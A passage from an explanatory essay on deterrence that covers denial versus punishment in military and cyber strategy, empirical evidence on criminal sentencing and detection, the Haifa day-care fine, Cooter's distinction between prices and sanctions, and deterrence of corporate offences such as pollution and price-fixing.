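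Denial forces can also make a threat of punishment more believable. Snyder argued that American troops on the border would act as a tripwire, because a Soviet attack on them would make a nuclear response more likely, and that a force able to prevent a quick conquest would stop the Soviet Union from presenting NATO with a fait accompli. Past a certain size, though, such a force would suggest that NATO wanted to avoid using nuclear weapons at all. According to Yamashita, Snyder estimated that adding forces would strengthen the nuclear threat up to about 40 divisions and weaken it beyond that. Solomon (2013) is more sceptical of tripwires, arguing that token forces add little if the attacker sees a conventional option they can't block, and that a defender able to blunt an attack is also likely to look more resolved. The two views conflict mainly over large forces, and neither establishes how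 a Soviet leader would have interpreted such forces.

### A threshold in AI security

Denial can deter an attacker without making an attack impossible. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, calculate how good a defence has to be to do this. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a choice first, and the other sees it and responds. In their model, the defender of an AI system decides how much to spend on finding flaws and on repairing them after an attack. The attacker then decides how much effort to put into finding a flaw before the defender does. An attacker who succeeds profits until the defender repairs the flaw, and faces no punishment.

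The attacker gives up completely when

m × μ ≥ ve / c

where m is the rate at which the defender finds the flaw, μ the rate at which it repairs a successful attack, v the attacker's profit per day, e the rate at which one unit of effort finds the flaw, and c the cost of that unit. Suppose v is 1,000, e is 0.01 per day and c is 50, so the threshold is 0.2. A defender that takes ten days on average to find the flaw and two to repair an attack scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the attacker wins the race half the time. If the defender halves both times, it reaches 0.2 and the attacker has no reason to start.

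A prize a hundred times as large raises the threshold a hundredfold, to 20. The defender could meet it by working ten times as fast, finding the flaw in half a day and repairing an attack in under two and a half hours, but may not want to. Majumdar and Chavan show that, if the repair rate is fixed, full deterrence is worthwhile only when the cost of extra discovery is below a certain limit, and that limit falls to a hundredth of its level when the prize grows a hundredfold. Above the limit, a sensible defender accepts some successful attacks, as Becker's government accepts some crime.

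### Objections to denial

Majumdar and Chavan assume that the attacker sees how good the defence is, but Martin Libicki, a specialist in cyberwar, argues in Wilner and Wenger's book that a hacker can learn whether a target is impenetrable only by trying to penetrate it. Hackers also incur most of their costs before they attack, so their confidence in their own preparations decides whether they strike. Libicki therefore thinks denial has poor prospects in cyberspace. A defender could advertise its defences, but the details that would convince an attacker may also help the attacker get round them.

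Attackers can also find ways around a defence. Suppose the actor in the running example has two routes to its prize of 100, each with an 80 per cent chance of success. A defence that cuts the chance to 10 per cent on one route does not deter the actor, who can take the other and still expect 70. Gallagher accepts that denial requires the defender to know where an attack will come and to have forces there beforehand. During the Cold War, both superpowers responded to missile defences with decoys and missiles that carried several warheads. The threat of punishment applies whichever route the attacker takes, provided that the defender can tell who attacked.

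Defences can also look like preparation for an attack. A missile shield that could stop a full-scale strike might instead be used to stop the few missiles that survived its owner's first strike. In the standoff above, if the shield raised its owner's chance of escaping retaliation from 0.1 to 0.5, the prize needed to justify striking first would fall from 9,100 to 1,020. A rival that notices this has more reason to fear an attack, so its value of restraint, r, falls. The defence may therefore have made war more likely even though it lowered q. Snyder recorded a related complaint from Europeans that American plans for fighting a limited nuclear war would provoke the Soviet Union.

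There is little evidence that denial has changed an opponent's mind. Reviewing *Deterrence by Denial* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Richard Marsh finds that its chapters on Israeli defences and Japanese missile defence don't connect those defences to any enemy's decision to hold back. Nakao cites studies by Robert Pape and by Monica Toft and Yuri Zhukov that found denial more effective than punishment, but Pape studied bombing during wars, which is closer to compellence (forcing an opponent to change course) than to deterrence. Patt and Clark, who want the Pentagon to abandon deterrence by denial, point out that neither the risk of denial nor the risk of punishment stopped Russia from invading Ukraine. The invasion counts against both strategies as practised, but it doesn't show whether Russian leaders thought Ukraine was weak or wanted it badly enough to gamble.

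Some of the confusion is about what counts as deterrence. Zilincik (2026), in *Legacies Worth Considering*, argues that current writing on denial mixes two traditions, coercion and control. Destroying bombers on the ground is a form of control, because it stops an attack whatever their owner wants to do. Visible air defences that persuade the owner to keep the bombers at home are coercion. John Sawyer, another contributor to Wilner and Wenger's book, would call even that "dissuasion", because the obstacle is already in place and the defender isn't promising to do anything in response to an attack.

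### Entanglement and norms

Nye lists four ways to prevent hostile acts in cyberspace: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms. He concedes that purists would not call the last two deterrence.

Entanglement means that the two sides depend on each other, so a successful attack also hurts the attacker, which lowers B. If the actor in the running example would lose 70 in trade by succeeding, its prize shrinks from 100 to 30, acting is worth 14, and it holds back without anyone having to retaliate. Nye's example is from 2009, when the Chinese army urged its government to sell dollar reserves to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank replied that the sale would be very costly for China, and the government sided with the bank. North Korea trades little with the rest of the world, so it has much less to lose.

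Norms mostly raise pS, with other governments and the public imposing the penalty. Snyder wrote, in a passage Nye quotes, that the prospect of losing moral standing, and with it political standing, among uncommitted countries might hold an aggressor back. That penalty depends on somebody identifying the offender. Snyder also mentioned conscience, which works even if nobody finds out and so acts like an increase in k.

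Entanglement can fail if the deterrer uses it as a weapon. The United States and Japan traded with each other before 1941, but the American embargo on exports led Japanese leaders to fear that their country would be strangled if they did nothing. The embargo lowered r in the condition, and Nye considers it one reason for the attack on Pearl Harbor.

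## Do people respond to penalties as the price model predicts?

The deterrence condition predicts that ordinary lawbreakers will offend less when the expected penalty, pS, rises. It also predicts that, if they are indifferent to risk, it won't matter whether pS rises because punishment becomes more likely or more severe. The first prediction has held up fairly well, but the second has mostly failed, because people seem to care more about the certainty of punishment than about its severity.

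Chalfin and McCrary's *Criminal Deterrence* (2017) reviewed about two decades of economic research and found considerable evidence that, as Becker expected, crime falls when there are more police and when legal work is attractive. It found far less evidence that crime falls when sentences get harsher. The criminologist Daniel Nagin had reached a similar view in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US government summary of Nagin's essay, lists first that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the punishment does. Even a severe sentence has little effect on offenders who see only a slim chance of arrest.

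Nagin's claim is about arrest, which is only one part of p. If police arrest 30 per cent of burglars, and courts convict 60 per cent of those arrested and imprison half of those convicted, a burglar's chance of prison is 9 per cent. Extra police raise the arrest rate, but a law that makes prison mandatory raises the imprisonment rate, so evidence about police cannot show that such a law would deter crime equally well.

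The effect of severity is also hard to measure. A long prison sentence keeps the prisoner off the street, so a fall in crime after a harsher law may not be due to deterrence. Governments also tend to toughen sentences when crime is already rising. Researchers can avoid the first problem by studying extra years added to sentences that offenders would have served anyway, because the extra years keep nobody in prison longer until the original sentence would have ended. Kessler and Levitt did this for a California law that added five years for some serious repeat offenders, and found that some crime rates fell by 4 per cent soon afterwards.

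### Longer sentences

A cleaner test came from Italy. In July 2006 the Italian parliament, under pressure over crowded prisons, took three years off the sentence of almost everyone who had committed a crime before 2 May that year. Mafia offences, terrorism, sex crimes and a few others did not qualify. Italian prisons held 60,710 people on 31 July and 38,847 the next day. But anyone who committed a new crime within five years and was sentenced to more than two years for it would also have to serve the time the pardon had forgiven, which ranged from one month to three years.

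So two thieves with the same original sentence could be released on the same day, one facing an extra year in prison if he reoffended and the other facing two, only because the first had gone to prison a year earlier. Drago, Galbiati and Vertova recognised in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (2009) that this difference was close to random. They followed 20,950 former prisoners for seven months and counted those charged and imprisoned again as reoffenders, who made up 11.5 per cent of the group.

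Within each length of original sentence, the former prisoners were split into halves with more and less forgiven time. Of the half with less, 8.5 months on average, 12.9 per cent reoffended, compared with 10.2 per cent of the half with more, 19.7 months on average. Across the whole group, each additional month of threatened prison cut the chance of reoffending by 0.16 percentage points, a relative fall of about 1.3 per cent.

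Drago and colleagues calculate from this that a 1 per cent longer expected sentence reduces reoffending by about 0.74 per cent over seven months, and by somewhat less than 0.5 per cent over a year. That effect is large for this literature, but under Becker's model it is too small for longer sentences to cut the total time people spend in prison. At 0.74, a 10 per cent longer sentence prevents only about 7 per cent of offences, so the prison population grows.

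Each month of forgiven time both increases the threatened penalty and shortens the time served, so the data cannot separate the two effects. Drago and colleagues assume that time served makes no difference to reoffending. If longer stays reduce reoffending, as one study of prisoners in the US state of Georgia suggests, the threat had a larger effect than they estimate. Police also failed to find the offender in about 78 per cent of crimes reported in Italy in 2006, so many former prisoners must have reoffended without being counted.

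The other limits concern the sample. Everyone in it had been to prison, and Drago and colleagues note that people who never have may respond differently. Former prisoners with original sentences above 69 months, presumably the most dangerous, hardly responded.

California's three-strikes law of 1994 doubled the usual sentence for any later felony if the person already had one conviction for a serious or violent felony (a "strike"). A person with two strikes faced 25 years to life for the next felony, even a non-violent one, until voters narrowed the rule in 2012. Comparing people with two strikes to people with one would reveal little about deterrence, because those with two have been more active in crime all along.

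Helland and Tabarrok (2007), in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, relied instead on the uncertainty of trial outcomes. They compared people convicted of a second strikeable offence with people tried for one but convicted of an offence that did not count as a strike. Prosecutors had accused both groups of similar offences, but only the first group now faced 25 years for a third strike. That group's felony arrest rate was 17 to 20 per cent lower.

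The reduction is real but small for the size of the threat. Suppose the one-strike group faced ten years for the same felony, which is a high estimate. The other group then faced a threat two and a half times as large and had a fifth fewer arrests. By contrast, the Italian estimate implies that a sentence 50 per cent longer would cut reoffending by about 35 per cent. Helland and Tabarrok thought that the crimes prevented were not worth the cost of so many decades in prison.

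Helland and Tabarrok's method works only if the verdict was a matter of luck. If the people who escaped the second strike had better lawyers, or weaker evidence against them because they had done less, the groups differed from the start. To check for this, Helland and Tabarrok ran the same comparison in states with no such law. We can learn little from their work about the effect on people with no strikes, or on statewide crime, where the evidence is murkier. Macallair and Males found that counties that enforced the law strictly saw almost no benefit. Marvell and Moody compared American states and found more murders after three-strikes laws, as Stigler's argument about marginal deterrence would predict.

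### A higher chance of detection

The best experiment on p, the probability of a penalty, comes from tax. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, worked with the Danish tax authority on a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. In the first year the authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters to randomly chosen employees in both halves. It told some that it would certainly audit them, and others that it would audit half of the people who received the same letter. The letters went out after the tax year had ended, so recipients could change what they reported but not what they had earned.

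The audits showed that Danes evade tax on roughly 0.3 per cent of the income that employers, banks and pension funds report directly to the tax authority, but on something like 40 per cent of self-reported income. Overall evasion is modest because third parties report most Danish income.

Both the earlier audit and the letter led people to report more of the income that only they knew about. Neither affected income that a third party had already reported, because there was almost no cheating to deter. People who thought an audit was certain responded more than those who thought the chance was 50%.

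These results help explain why most people pay their taxes, even when the expected penalty looks as small as the two cents on the dollar in Polinsky and Shavell's American figures. The audit rate understates p for most income. If an employee leaves out a salary that the employer has reported, a computer compares the two figures, so p is close to 1. With the American penalty of 20 per cent, the expected cost of evading a dollar of tax is then about $1.20. The Danish study's title asks whether people are unwilling or unable to cheat, and for most income they are unable.

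Kleven and colleagues did not vary the penalty, so they can't compare the effect of doubling the fine with the effect of sending letters. Their auditors missed a good deal of cash and money held abroad, so the true figure for hidden income is probably higher. The letters did not go to the self-employed, who have the most to hide. A personal letter from the tax office also makes an audit far more vivid than a published audit rate does, and nobody knows whether people would still take such letters seriously if they arrived every spring.

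### Why certainty counts for more

Becker's own explanation was that offenders like taking risks, but the simplest explanation is ignorance. Nagin's fourth point in the National Institute of Justice summary is that harsher laws do little, partly because offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes. Burglars may not hear that a legislature has doubled the sentence for burglary, but they can see a patrol car at the end of the street.

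In a recent review for NSI, a research firm that works for the US military, Tyler separates actual risk from subjective risk, which is a person's own estimate of the chance of being caught. The two are often far apart, and behaviour follows subjective risk, as Bentham's distinction between real and apparent punishment would suggest. Tyler ranks the perceived likelihood of punishment first among the influences on people, then its speed, then its severity. On this view, being punished matters mainly because it changes a person's estimate of the chance of being punished again. Evidently punishment doesn't always change that estimate enough. Doleac's *Encouraging Desistance from Crime* reports that half of the people who leave American prisons are back inside within three years, although some of that must come from the low r of somebody with a criminal record and no job.

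Although the Italian pardon changed the severity of punishment, it fits this account better than it first seems to, because everyone it affected had good reason to know exactly how many months were at stake.

Another explanation is that people discount the future. For someone who gives each year 10 per cent less weight than the year before, a five-year sentence counts as much as 4.1 undiscounted years, and a ten-year sentence as much as 6.5. Doubling the sentence adds only about 60 per cent to the penalty. For someone who gives each year half the weight of the year before, doubling the sentence adds about 3 per cent. Doubling the *chance* of the five-year sentence doubles the expected penalty for both of them.

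American teenagers face much harsher sentences once they turn eighteen, but Lee and McCrary found that they hardly offended less after that birthday. The leading explanation is poor self-control. Levitt had earlier studied the same move from juvenile to adult courts and found that young people respond at least as much as adults. In the Italian data, former prisoners under 25 also responded about as much as older ones. The evidence on impatience among the young is therefore mixed, and the theory is better established than the measurements.

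Much of the cost of a conviction may also come from losses other than the sentence, such as work and reputation. Suppose arrest alone costs a person 60 in these losses, the sentence costs another 40, and the chance of both is 20 per cent. The expected price is 20. Doubling the chance raises it to 40, while doubling the sentence raises it only to 28. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017), a summary of this research, notes that repeat offenders have already suffered the informal losses. For them only the 40 is left, so doubling the sentence raises the expected price as much as doubling the chance. That could be one reason why people with prison records in Italy and California responded to longer sentences, when there is so little evidence that other people do.

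Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, holds that when people are told the chances of an outcome, they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. With the values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for losses in 1992, a 1 per cent chance gets a weight of about 4 per cent, a 2 per cent chance about 6 per cent and an even chance about 45 per cent. The step from no risk to a 1 per cent risk therefore matters nearly twice as much as the step from 1 to 2 per cent. Nagin and the economist Steven Durlauf used this tendency to explain why police patrols at a few high-crime corners, where offenders previously saw almost no risk, can have such large effects.

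On its own, however, the tendency to overweight small probabilities supports severity, although prospect theory is often given as a reason why certainty matters more. People give a 0.25 per cent chance of a fine about six times its proper weight, which would make Becker's rare, enormous fine work better than he thought. But Kahneman and Tversky also observed that people sometimes ignore very unlikely events, and a driver who treats a one-in-400 chance as zero won't care how big the fine is. Whether people overweight or ignore the risk seems to depend on whether anything brings it to mind.

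### The day-care fine

All of these findings are about how strongly people respond to a penalty. In one well-known case they responded in the wrong direction.

In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied late pickups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, between January and June 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the children. The contract gave the closing time but no penalty for missing it. For four weeks, research assistants counted late arrivals. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres posted a notice that parents who came ten or more minutes late would be fined 10 shekels per child, about $2.70 at the time. The other four centres changed nothing. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation, and the counting continued for another four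 weeks.

These are the average numbers of late arrivals per centre per week, worked out from the published counts:

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First month of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Whole period of the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine ended (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine was removed. All six centres had more late parents in the last month than before the fine.

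The fine was small. A babysitter in Haifa earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and a parking ticket cost 75. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would have stopped lateness, and a small response to this one would not have been surprising. But the increase in lateness needs explaining, and there are two rival accounts of it.

The preferred explanation in "A Fine Is a Price" is that the fine changed parents' beliefs about the penalty for lateness, which fits the price model. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often. Suppose a parent saw a 2 per cent chance that one more late pickup would cost the child's place, and valued the place at 1,000 shekels. The expected price of being late was 20 shekels. The notice then announced a 10-shekel fine and mentioned nothing worse, so parents could conclude that nothing worse would happen. The expected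 price fell to 10 shekels. This would explain why lateness climbed over several weeks, as parents tested how far they could go, and why removing the fine did not reduce it, since parents had learned that the centre was lenient.

The other explanation, which made the study famous, is that parents had been coming on time out of consideration for the teachers, and the fine turned the teachers' patience into a service parents could buy. Economists call this the crowding out of norms. If guilt deters a parent as much as a charge of 15 would, and a fine of 10 removes the guilt, the fine has lowered the total price of being late by 5. The guilt may not return when the fine is removed. The way the centres collected the fine probably made things worse. As Living Economics, a teaching website, points out, they added it to the monthly bill next to the ordinary charges, at a flat rate, and hardly anyone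 else knew who had been late.

Both accounts fit the study's results, so the results can't show which is right. The study was also small, with the fine applied in six centres and two more centres dropping out because their records were incomplete. Four weeks is also a short time for judging whether a norm has permanently disappeared.

Later work has made the result look less general. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) presented the Haifa situation to people recruited online as a set of survey questions. The fine reduced how late respondents expected to be, and they showed no sign of the shift in moral attitudes that crowding out requires. This is weak evidence against a field experiment, because respondents only imagined the fine and faced none of the real delays that make people late, but it does mean that the effect isn't automatic.

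Asnières-sur-Seine, a town of about 83,000 people outside Paris, provides a real case. From January 2013 it fined parents who collected their children late from any of its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, found that the average number of late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, a drop of nearly 40 per cent. They had no comparison group, so something else could have produced part of the fall. Lateness was also rare to begin with, at about 0.6 per cent of pickups, so the town was working on a small and perhaps unusual group of parents. (The mayor told the council about one who had been seen shopping in the supermarket before turning up an hour late.)

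Deschamps and Pénin think the town succeeded because it designed the fine differently. It consulted parents first and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff. It said little about money, and late pickups had cost it only around €9,000 in 2012. The fine also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude the child as a last resort. Their explanation mostly appeals to norms. But Gneezy and Rustichini believe the Haifa parents stopped fearing exclusion, which the French town explicitly threatened, so the French result supports the beliefs account at least as well.

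Crowding out also has support outside day care, mostly from studies of payments. Deschamps and Pénin cite early research in which moderate payments reduced the amount of blood students offered to give, while larger ones raised it again, and a Swiss study in which people became less willing to accept a nuclear waste site nearby when offered compensation. Gneezy and Rustichini found the same pattern in another experiment, in which children collected money for charity. They concluded that it is better to pay enough or not at all. Applied to fines, this would mean that low penalties are the dangerous ones, because they are big enough to replace the norm but too small to deter people.

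### Prices and sanctions

In his 1984 article *Prices and Sanctions*, the American legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished prices from sanctions. A price is what a person must pay to do something the law allows, while a sanction is what the law imposes for doing something it forbids. A parking meter charges a price, and the driver who pays has done nothing wrong. A fine for blocking a fire engine is a sanction, and paying it does not make the parking acceptable.

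Cooter argued that prices and sanctions produce different behaviour. Suppose the first minute of lateness is worth about 30 to a parent and each later minute is worth one less, so that a parent who pays nothing comes half an hour late. If the centre charges 6 a minute, the parent comes 24 minutes late. At 12 a minute the parent comes 18 minutes late, and at 15 a minute, 15 minutes late, so each change in the price changes the behaviour. Suppose instead that the centre allows ten minutes and imposes a single large penalty on anyone who exceeds them. The remaining twenty minutes are worth 200 in total to the parent, so any certain penalty above 200 keeps the parent to ten minutes, and raising it from 250 to 500 has no further effect.

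A price therefore has to be accurate, while a sanction only has to be large enough. For this reason Cooter recommended prices where officials can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is desirable, and sanctions where they know what people ought to do but can't easily measure the harm when people don't do it. Sanctions should also increase for repeated or deliberate violations, since someone who deliberately breaks a rule for the third time evidently needs a stronger reason to stop. Prices don't need to rise in either case. A tenth hour at a parking meter, for example, costs about the same as the first.

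The Haifa centres meant their fine as a sanction, but it looked like a price because it was modest, stayed the same for repeat offences and was added to the bill. The French town's fine rose with repeat offences and ended in exclusion, so parents could not mistake it for the price of a late-collection service. A fine can become a sanction without any change in its expected value if, for example, it comes with a reprimand or the next fine is larger. Whether people see it that way has to be tested in each case.

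### From individuals to organisations

Some of this should hold for companies and government departments as well as for burglars. A regulator that sees only what a company chooses to report is in the same position as the Danish tax authority with self-reported income. If it also receives records from the company's bank or suppliers, it can raise p sharply without more inspections. A small fixed penalty is at least as likely to be treated as a fee by an organisation that can budget for it as by an individual.

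In theory, the size of a penalty should matter more to companies than to individuals. Ignorance and impatience make severe penalties less effective against street crime, but they are less of a problem for an organisation that can pay lawyers to read the statute. To a company that discounts at 10 per cent a year, a fine due in five years still counts for 62 per cent of its face value.

That assumes the company decides as one person, and it doesn't. The manager who approves a risky decision may have left before the fine arrives, and the shareholders will pay it. Unless part of the penalty falls on the manager personally, it may hardly matter to them, however large it is for the company. Individual employees also have norms. An engineer may refuse to sign off on something dangerous because it is wrong, then give way once the legal department has estimated the fine and found it affordable. Neither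 the Haifa study nor its replications tested anything like that, but if crowding out happens among parents who know the teacher by name, there is no obvious reason why it shouldn't happen among employees.

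## Do companies respond to penalties?

*Does Crime Pay?* (Connor and Lande, 2019) explains why a company with a compliance programme and good lawyers may still break the law. Its example is a manager whose division is losing money and who may soon lose their job. A secret agreement with competitors to raise prices would solve the problem. The manager has got ahead by taking risks and thinks that only fools leave enough evidence for a conviction.

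A fine can be large enough to deter a company but not the manager who acts for it. Suppose an illegal agreement would add $50 million to the company's profit and carry a 25 per cent chance of a $300 million fine. The expected fine is $75 million, so the company would do better to obey the law. The manager would keep the job and earn a bonus, together worth $1 million, and would face a 25 per cent chance of losing $2 million in future earnings. The manager's expected loss is $500,000, which is less than the gain, so the manager goes ahead.

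Shareholders have only a limited reason to stop a company from doing harm. Someone who paid $10,000 for shares cannot lose more than $10,000, however much harm the company does, and usually keeps any dividends it has already paid. The judgment-proof problem, in which raising a penalty beyond what someone can lose adds no deterrence, therefore applies to the owners too.

Large organisations also split the knowledge needed for the calculation among different people. An engineer may know about a fault, an accountant the cost of repairing it and a lawyer the penalty, and perhaps nobody combines the three. The economist Kenneth Boulding compared a corporation to an elephant that plods along, oblivious to its riders. Connor and Lande doubt that many would-be price-fixers have more than a vague idea of the odds, but think their lawyers can roughly estimate p and S.

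### What the reviews found

The broadest survey of the evidence, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), is inconclusive. The researchers collected 265 studies of laws, inspections and punishments aimed at companies and their managers, converted the results to common scales, and averaged them separately for each kind of measure and offender. Of the 25 averages they could calculate, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant.

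Across ten estimates, the average correlation between punishing companies and their compliance was 0.08, which means differences in punishment account for less than 1 per cent of the differences in offending. The margin of error runs from just below zero to 0.18, so the data are as compatible with a modest effect as with no effect. Combining several kinds of measure did slightly better, with correlations of 0.11 for companies and 0.10 for individuals, and was the only approach that worked consistently for both.

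Flaws in the studies can bias the results in either direction. Older studies, and those that did not control for other influences, tended to find stronger deterrence, which suggests that some of the measured effect was not real. But regulators also tend to punish the worst offenders, so comparing companies at a single moment can show more offending where there is more punishment, even if every fine deters. Some of the averages showed this pattern. Simpson and colleagues conjecture that heavy regulation may provoke defiance, but the regulators' choice of targets seems at least as likely an explanation.

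Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) analysed 80 estimates from 58 studies in *What Works?*. Among measures used alone, they found a significant deterrent effect only for regulatory policy, which includes inspections, and no detectable effect for punishment. This fits the evidence that individuals respond more to the chance of detection than to the size of the penalty. But the averages combine insider trading, corruption and water pollution, so they can't show much about any one of them.

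### Pollution inspections

Research on a single kind of offence gives clearer results. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, reviewed studies of pollution control, mostly in the United States. They found that inspections and penalties substantially reduce later violations, both at the targeted company and at others, and also reduce emissions.

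The best example of companies responding to penalties comes from American pulp and paper mills. Shimshack and Ward (2005) linked fines for water pollution to the mills' later compliance in each state. One additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year, and the effect on other companies was almost as strong as on the one fined. They detected no effect from non-monetary sanctions.

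The fall is smaller in absolute terms, because about 98 per cent of mills met their limits in an average month. For every 100 mills, a two-thirds cut prevents between one and two violations a month. That is still a large effect for one fine, and Shimshack and Ward attribute it to the regulator's reputation. When a mill's managers hear that the state has fined a competitor, they raise their own estimate of p.

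That estimate has to do a lot of the work, because the fines are small. According to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012), the US Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement in 2011 forced companies to spend about $19 billion on controlling pollution and to pay $168 million in fines. The fines were less than 1 per cent of the spending. Suppose a company saves 100 by not buying a filter and has a 20 per cent chance of an order to buy it and pay a fine of 1. The expected cost of waiting is about 20, so a company that only did the arithmetic would wait. (The agency can also prosecute managers, and those whom courts convicted that year faced a combined 89 years in prison.)

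### Publicity

Publicity can make one penalty affect many companies. In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety law, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. OSHA did not announce the rule publicly. Chance largely determined whether a factory's penalty fell just above or just below the threshold, so Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, could treat the publicity almost as an experiment.

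Johnson found that after a press release, inspectors recorded 1.7 fewer violations on average at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, a fall of 73 per cent. Serious accidents also became less common. Inspecting a workplace directly reduces violations at its later inspections by 28 to 48 per cent. In a 2017 draft, Johnson estimated that OSHA would need at least 40 more inspections to match the effect of one press release. The published estimate is 210. Both numbers are large, though the exact figure evidently depends on the assumptions.

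Only workplaces in areas with strong unions improved. If the press releases had worked by reminding managers that inspectors exist, they should have worked everywhere. Johnson argues that workers who read about a neighbouring factory can demand safer conditions or higher pay, and that employers give way first where workers have more bargaining power. In the deterrence condition, pressure from workers raises S by adding a cost on top of the fine. It may also raise p, since OSHA also inspects workplaces after employees complain. Johnson (2022) also reported larger effects where local newspapers were healthy.

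### Lost business

Investors, lenders and customers can also punish a company, sometimes far more heavily than a court does. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pursued for misrepresenting their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. Karpoff and colleagues estimated the reputational penalty at more than 7.5 times as much, or about $176 million for the average company. They defined this penalty as the fall in the present value of future cash flows because customers buy less and lenders and suppliers offer the company worse terms.

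Companies accused of pollution, unlike those accused of fraud, seem to lose little from damage to their reputation. Mirova, an investment firm, summarises a study in which companies accused of breaking environmental laws lost 0.62 per cent of their share value on average, while their legal penalties averaged 2.26 per cent of it. The penalties were enough to explain the loss, and the part due to reputation was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The usual explanation is that fraud harms people who can stop doing business with the company, whereas pollution may harm people who never bought anything from it.

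Connor and Lande cite evidence that news of a price-fixing fine moves a company's share price by less than 1 per cent on average. This suggests little damage to its reputation, even though the victims are customers. One possible reason is that the other main suppliers were in the cartel too, so customers have nowhere else to go. The threat of losing business therefore deters best where victims find out, deal directly with the offender and have an alternative.

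### Does price-fixing pay?

Among corporate crimes, cartels have the best figures for the deterrence condition. Connor and Lande (2012), in *Price-Fixing*, examined 75 cartels that operated in the United States or internationally. The median cartel gained extra revenue equal to about 19 per cent of its sales and faced sanctions equal to about 17 per cent. The sanctions include fines, settlements with customers and prison time, with each year in prison valued at $6 million. The chance of discovery and conviction was 20 to 24 per cent.

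If a cartel has a 22 per cent chance of being convicted and the penalty is 17 per cent of sales, the expected penalty is about 4 per cent of sales. Running a cartel costs almost nothing, because a few executives from each company meet now and then. Nearly all cartels manage to raise prices, so the expected gain is about 19 per cent of sales. Joining is therefore worth about 15 per cent of sales more than staying out. Even if the authorities were certain to convict every cartel, members would still gain about 2 per cent of sales.

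At the present rate of detection, sanctions would have to exceed about 86 per cent of sales, five times their present level, to remove the incentive to collude. This figure follows the rule of dividing harm by the probability of punishment (19 per cent of sales divided by 0.22), with the overcharge standing for both harm and gain. If the chance of conviction rose to 50 per cent, sanctions of 40 per cent of sales would be enough. Connor and Lande conclude that 73 of the 75 cartels received too small a penalty, and that sanctions reached only 9 to 21 per cent of the proper level, depending on how one averages.

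Estimates of cartel overcharges are open to dispute. Boyer and Kotchoni (2015), in *How Much Do Cartel Overcharge?*, reanalysed 1,119 estimates that Connor had gathered, which ranged from zero to 1,800 per cent. Some came from methods that exaggerate the overcharge. For example, if companies in a competitive market would charge 20 per cent above cost, and a cartel raises that price by 10 per cent, an analyst who assumes that competition pushes prices down to cost will report an overcharge of 32 per cent. After correcting for such biases, Boyer and Kotchoni put the typical overcharge at about 16 per cent. This weakens the case for the largest penalties but doesn't reverse the result, because a gain of 16 is still four times an expected penalty of 4.

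Allain, Boyer and colleagues point out in *Are cartel fines optimal?* that a fine can break up a cartel without making it unprofitable, because a cartel lasts only if its members don't gain by cheating on one another. Suppose collusion earns each member 10 a year, cheating earns 60 once and then ends the cartel, and members value each year's earnings at 90 per cent of the previous year's. Colluding for ever is worth 100, so nobody cheats. An expected fine of 5 a year cuts that to 50, while cheating is worth 55 after one year's fine. Members therefore cheat and the cartel collapses, although it would still have made a profit every year. Allain and colleagues find that recent European Commission fines were high enough to deter in a significant number of cases.

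Another problem is that the sample includes only cartels that formed, 75 in all, so it leaves out companies that considered the penalties and decided not to collude. The figures show that price-fixing was profitable for most of the convicted companies, which is a serious failing, but they can't be used to estimate how many others the law deterred.

### Paying the first to confess

It is difficult to raise the chance of conviction when everyone who knows about a crime profits from it. Leniency programmes address this by offering immunity or a reduced penalty to the first cartel member that confesses. Suppose two companies would each pay 100 if convicted, and the chance of conviction is 20 per cent if neither confesses. Without leniency, staying silent has an expected cost of 20 and confessing costs 100, so both stay silent. If the first to confess pays nothing, staying silent still has an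 expected cost of 20 if the other company does the same, but costs 100 if the other confesses, so each company has a reason to confess first.

The incentive to confess is weaker while the cartel is still making money. If each company expects another 30 in profit, a company that trusts its partner gains 10 by staying silent and nothing by confessing. Once the cartel has collapsed, only the fine is left. This may be why companies often apply for leniency long after their cartel has collapsed, as Zhou and Gartner found in 16 years of European Commission decisions in *Delays in Leniency Application*. These confessions come too late to help the customers, but they can still deter new cartels, because a company thinking of joining one has to consider that any partner could turn it in years later.

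The United States reformed its leniency programme in 1993, promising automatic immunity to the first company that confessed before an investigation began. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, analysed every American cartel indictment over 20 years. If the reform improved detection, discoveries should have jumped at first as existing cartels came to light. If it also deterred cartels, discoveries should then have dropped below the old level because there were fewer cartels to find. The data fit both predictions, but the evidence for deterrence is indirect because nobody can count undiscovered cartels.

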